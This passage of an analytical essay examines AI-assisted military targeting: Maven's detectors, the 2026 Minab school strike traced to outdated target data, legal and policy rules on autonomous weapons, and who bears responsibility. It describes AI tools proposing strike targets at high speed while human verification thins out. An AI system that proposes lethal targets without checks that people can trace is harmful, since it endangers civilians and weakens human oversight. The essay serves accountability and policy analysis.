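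The software may still have contributed to the deaths by correctly detecting the vehicle, which might have driven on if nobody had noticed it. Suppose crews notice 20 civilian vehicles over several operations and wrongly judge 5% of them hostile, which leads to one mistaken strike. If software lets them notice 60 and their judgement is no better, they will make three mistaken strikes. They will also find more real threats, so this doesn't justify a worse detector. But a programmer who improves recall can also increase civilian harm, which is one possible explanation for the rise in deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived.

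### Minab: a school in a list of military sites

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts go up to 175.

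A preliminary US military inquiry found within two weeks that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school in Iran. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), US forces were attacking an adjacent base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

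Later reports explain how the data stayed out of date. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, describes satellite images in which walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. According to Erfan, the walls were there by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

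The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, it dates from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared, so it may have shown a school. In that case, examining the old imagery carefully would have helped more than getting newer imagery.

Even slow change makes an old list dangerous. If 1% of sites change use each year, a fraction 0.99^t of the entries will still be correct after t years. In a list of 1,000, about 68 entries would be wrong after seven years. About 182 would be wrong after 20 years, which was the age of some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s. Only some of the changed sites would have become schools, but a commander could not tell which ones from the list alone.

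US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff can prepare targets in advance, but Erfan reports that Bloomberg's sources described Maven cutting hours of work on target lists to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that job reviewed the site. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

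The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers have said that the general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. Outsiders therefore know about AI's part in the strike mostly from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ in emphasis. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the contributing causes, while the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

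Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Erfan treats the update as fixing the gap that led to the strike. The update doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, but it does suggest that an automatic check was feasible.

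### What a better understanding of the model could have changed

At Barisha, a heat map would presumably have highlighted the vehicle. An audit for shortcuts might have confirmed that the detector recognised vehicles by their shape, and the calibrated score might have been 0.99. All of this would have been accurate without showing who was inside. Knowing that the detection meant only "vehicle" could have helped, but a crew might forget this when a box appears in a program built for choosing targets. According to CSIS, a user can compare the available weapons in Maven Smart System and then order the strike in the same program, without the software having to establish that the object is hostile.

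At Minab, the reported error was in a database. Understanding an image-recognition model could not have corrected a target that came from a written entry. Maven Smart System displays detections, but it also proposes ways to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not say whether the school was one of them. Heat maps of a vehicle detector cannot show how such a list was produced.

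A recognition model could have helped at Minab if somebody had given it a different task. It could have compared each entry on the target list with recent images and flagged sites where walls, playgrounds or sports pitches had appeared. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian sites, and the model flags 8 of them along with 5% of the other 990. Analysts then have about 58 sites to examine. At half an hour each, that is 29 hours of work, or about three hours for a team of ten.

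The programmer and tester would need to understand this model as they would any other. If its training images all showed schools with brightly painted walls, it might miss a plain one. The two changed sites it missed would be among about 942 it did not flag. If staff took the lack of a flag as clearance, those two would be in more danger than before, because people would have stopped checking them. The staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence seem to have made a similar mistake by relying on a check that did not exist.

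Some checks don't need an image model. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Semafor found a fair amount of public information showing a school at the site. Such a search is easy to explain and test, and it might have been enough in this case.

### What the rules require

The most important duty falls on people, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it, though its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

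Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to meet this duty. Semafor's military experts point out that reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. That may excuse an individual reviewer, but it is a weak defence for the organisation that supplied the information and set the pace. The United States chose when to begin the campaign, so it had more time to decide than troops under fire do, and checking a fixed building against public maps takes minutes.

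The Protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. A 2023 update to the Pentagon's manual added a general presumption of civilian status. But a presumption helps only when somebody has a doubt, and the entry for Minab removed that doubt by listing the building as a military facility. A detector can create the same false certainty if it shows only its most likely label and not the second most likely.

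The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, include "traceable". This means that the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. The principle covers all military AI, including software that only advises, but outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it. It doesn't define "appropriate", so an operator who knows the error rates and a programmer who can inspect the weights could both meet it.

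Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons that cue possible targets to the operator, and it is generally exempt from the senior review. A detector built into an armed drone's controls could therefore fall under the directive's rules on testing and interfaces. It is less clear whether those rules cover analysis software that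 passes a location to a separate unit, because the software may not be part of a weapon system.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Of these texts, this is the closest to a legal requirement of understandability, but it is a proposal, and it concerns weapons that apply force without human intervention.

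UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts circulated in 2025 covered systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, and called for human judgement and control suited to the context. The negotiators work by consensus, so one state can block a text. They were due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

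| Rule | Legal force | Does it reach software that only advises? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to take feasible precautions | Law | Yes, through the people who rely on the software |
| "Traceable" principle | Pentagon policy | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon policy | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| Red Cross position (2021) | Proposal | No |
| UN drafts (2025) | Under negotiation | No |

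The texts that require the most understanding of a machine therefore exclude most of the software in this field, because a person still approves the strike. This exclusion makes sense if that person really checks the target. If an officer accepts detections every few seconds, the system is advisory mainly in a formal sense. Automation bias makes this a practical concern. Professor Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets".

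### Is reliability enough without understanding?

People who would accept an opaque detector with a good test record often point to medicines such as aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone could explain how they worked. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medical AI in 2019. Supporters of opaque detectors argue that if careful measurement is enough to justify using a drug that can kill, it should also be enough for software that marks objects in video.

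The first step of the argument holds, since a well-run trial is better evidence than a plausible mechanism, and doctors have abandoned many treatments that made sense in theory but failed in trials. The comparison with detectors is weaker, because a drug trial measures outcomes that matter, such as how many patients recover, while a detector test measures how many boxes the software draws correctly, which is more like checking that a pill dissolves. The military equivalent of a drug trial would compare crews with and without the software, counting the lawful targets they found and the civilians they harmed.

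Doctors also follow patients after treatment and report side effects, and regulators withdraw drugs. After a strike, the people who could report a mistake may be dead, and the military may reject survivors' claims, as it rejected Barakat's.

An opponent can study a detection system and adapt to it, so antibiotics, to which bacteria become resistant, are a better comparison than aspirin. Doctors used antibiotics without waiting for a full theory, but laboratories had to keep testing them, and knowing how a drug attacks bacteria helped chemists to modify it. Medicine therefore supports relying on measured performance, with continued checks, while conditions stay close to those of the trial, but not relying on last year's results in a new war.

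Defenders of opaque systems also argue that people are opaque. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they did not mention its position. An analyst who says that a vehicle "moved like a threat" may likewise be leaving out the real cause of that judgement. It would be a double standard to accept an analyst's invented explanation but reject a detector because it cannot accurately explain its output.

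This is a good reply to the view that stated reasons guarantee sound judgement, but a person can do things that a detector can't. A commander can ask an analyst what would change their mind, or whether they considered that the road leads to an olive press. An analyst can notice a playground even if it isn't on a list of labels. Different people may also make different mistakes, whereas if one copy of a model misidentifies a bus, every other copy that sees it from the same angle will tend to do the same.

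Minab complicates both sides of that comparison. Several human reviews failed to correct the database entry, and because they all depended on the same record, their errors were not independent either. The reason for treating the building as a target was easy to understand but wrong, since the database listed a school as a military facility. Understandability alone would not have protected the school, but commanders might have checked the entry if they had known a measured error rate for old database entries.

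A detector's test record covers the places and seasons in which testers filmed, and it may not apply elsewhere, as Maven's trouble with snow suggests. Critics of opaque systems argue that somebody therefore has to understand the model to know whether the record still applies, but explanations can seldom predict at present how a model will do somewhere new. Heat maps can miss a diffuse shortcut, and a list of features covers a small part of a network. A unit that moves to a new region would usually learn more from an afternoon of test flights. If it can't test, it has reason to use the detector only to suggest where to look, whether or not someone can explain the model.

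The argument from adversaries is stronger, because random trials don't show what an opponent will choose to do. A defender who knows which cues the model uses can see what an opponent might try to hide or imitate. That knowledge would be just as useful to the opponent, and it will always be incomplete, so it reduces the danger without removing it. Adding a second sensor that relies on different cues, such as radar alongside video, gives some protection even when nobody understands either model.

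How much people need to understand about the system therefore depends on how the detection will be used. For cueing, a record of the system's measured performance in similar conditions is probably enough, provided that a person with time and other evidence examines each result. That record is not enough for a strike, because even a perfectly reliable detection of a vehicle would not establish whether the vehicle is a lawful target. A complete explanation of the network would not establish this either.

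### Who is responsible for a mistake

The last argument for understanding these systems concerns blame. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. If an opaque detector creates the same problem, that would be a reason not to use it, however well it performs.

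The gap is much narrower when the software only advises. Suppose a model card states that the detector found 10 of 50 vehicles under netting, and a commander tells a convoy that a wooded road is clear because the screen shows no boxes. The commander is at fault for ignoring a known limit. If the contractor had hidden that result, the contractor would be at fault. If nobody had tested the detector under trees and the commander knew it, the commander would be at fault for relying on it there. Nobody needs to trace a path through the weights to make these judgements. The inside of the model matters more in judging whether the programmer should have expected the failure, for instance because every training image of a launcher came from the same valley.

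Some errors would remain even if everyone had acted reasonably, such as when a bomb's fin jams. The law doesn't require a culprit for every accident, but the people in charge are still legally expected to learn from each one. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires them to do so after Minab.

A more practical danger is that responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody has enough of it to act. At Minab, one agency supplied the data, officers at Central Command made the coordinates, staff expected the software to catch stale entries, and the software's maker said that this was not its job. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with earlier US mistakes, including the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Jack Shanahan, the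 retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career whose posts were hard to fill by 2017. Both observations place the main failure in the institution, which can address it by naming, before a campaign starts, the person who must confirm that each entry is current.

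Holding anyone responsible also depends on records of how the software was used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a US military spokesperson's statement that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. That is hard to reconcile with the "traceable" principle. If investigators can't establish whether a detection played any part in a strike, they can't examine whether the detection was wrong, the operator misread it, or the commander gave it too much weight. To fix this, the strike record would only need to include the identity number of each detection that someone used, which requires no advance in explaining neural networks.
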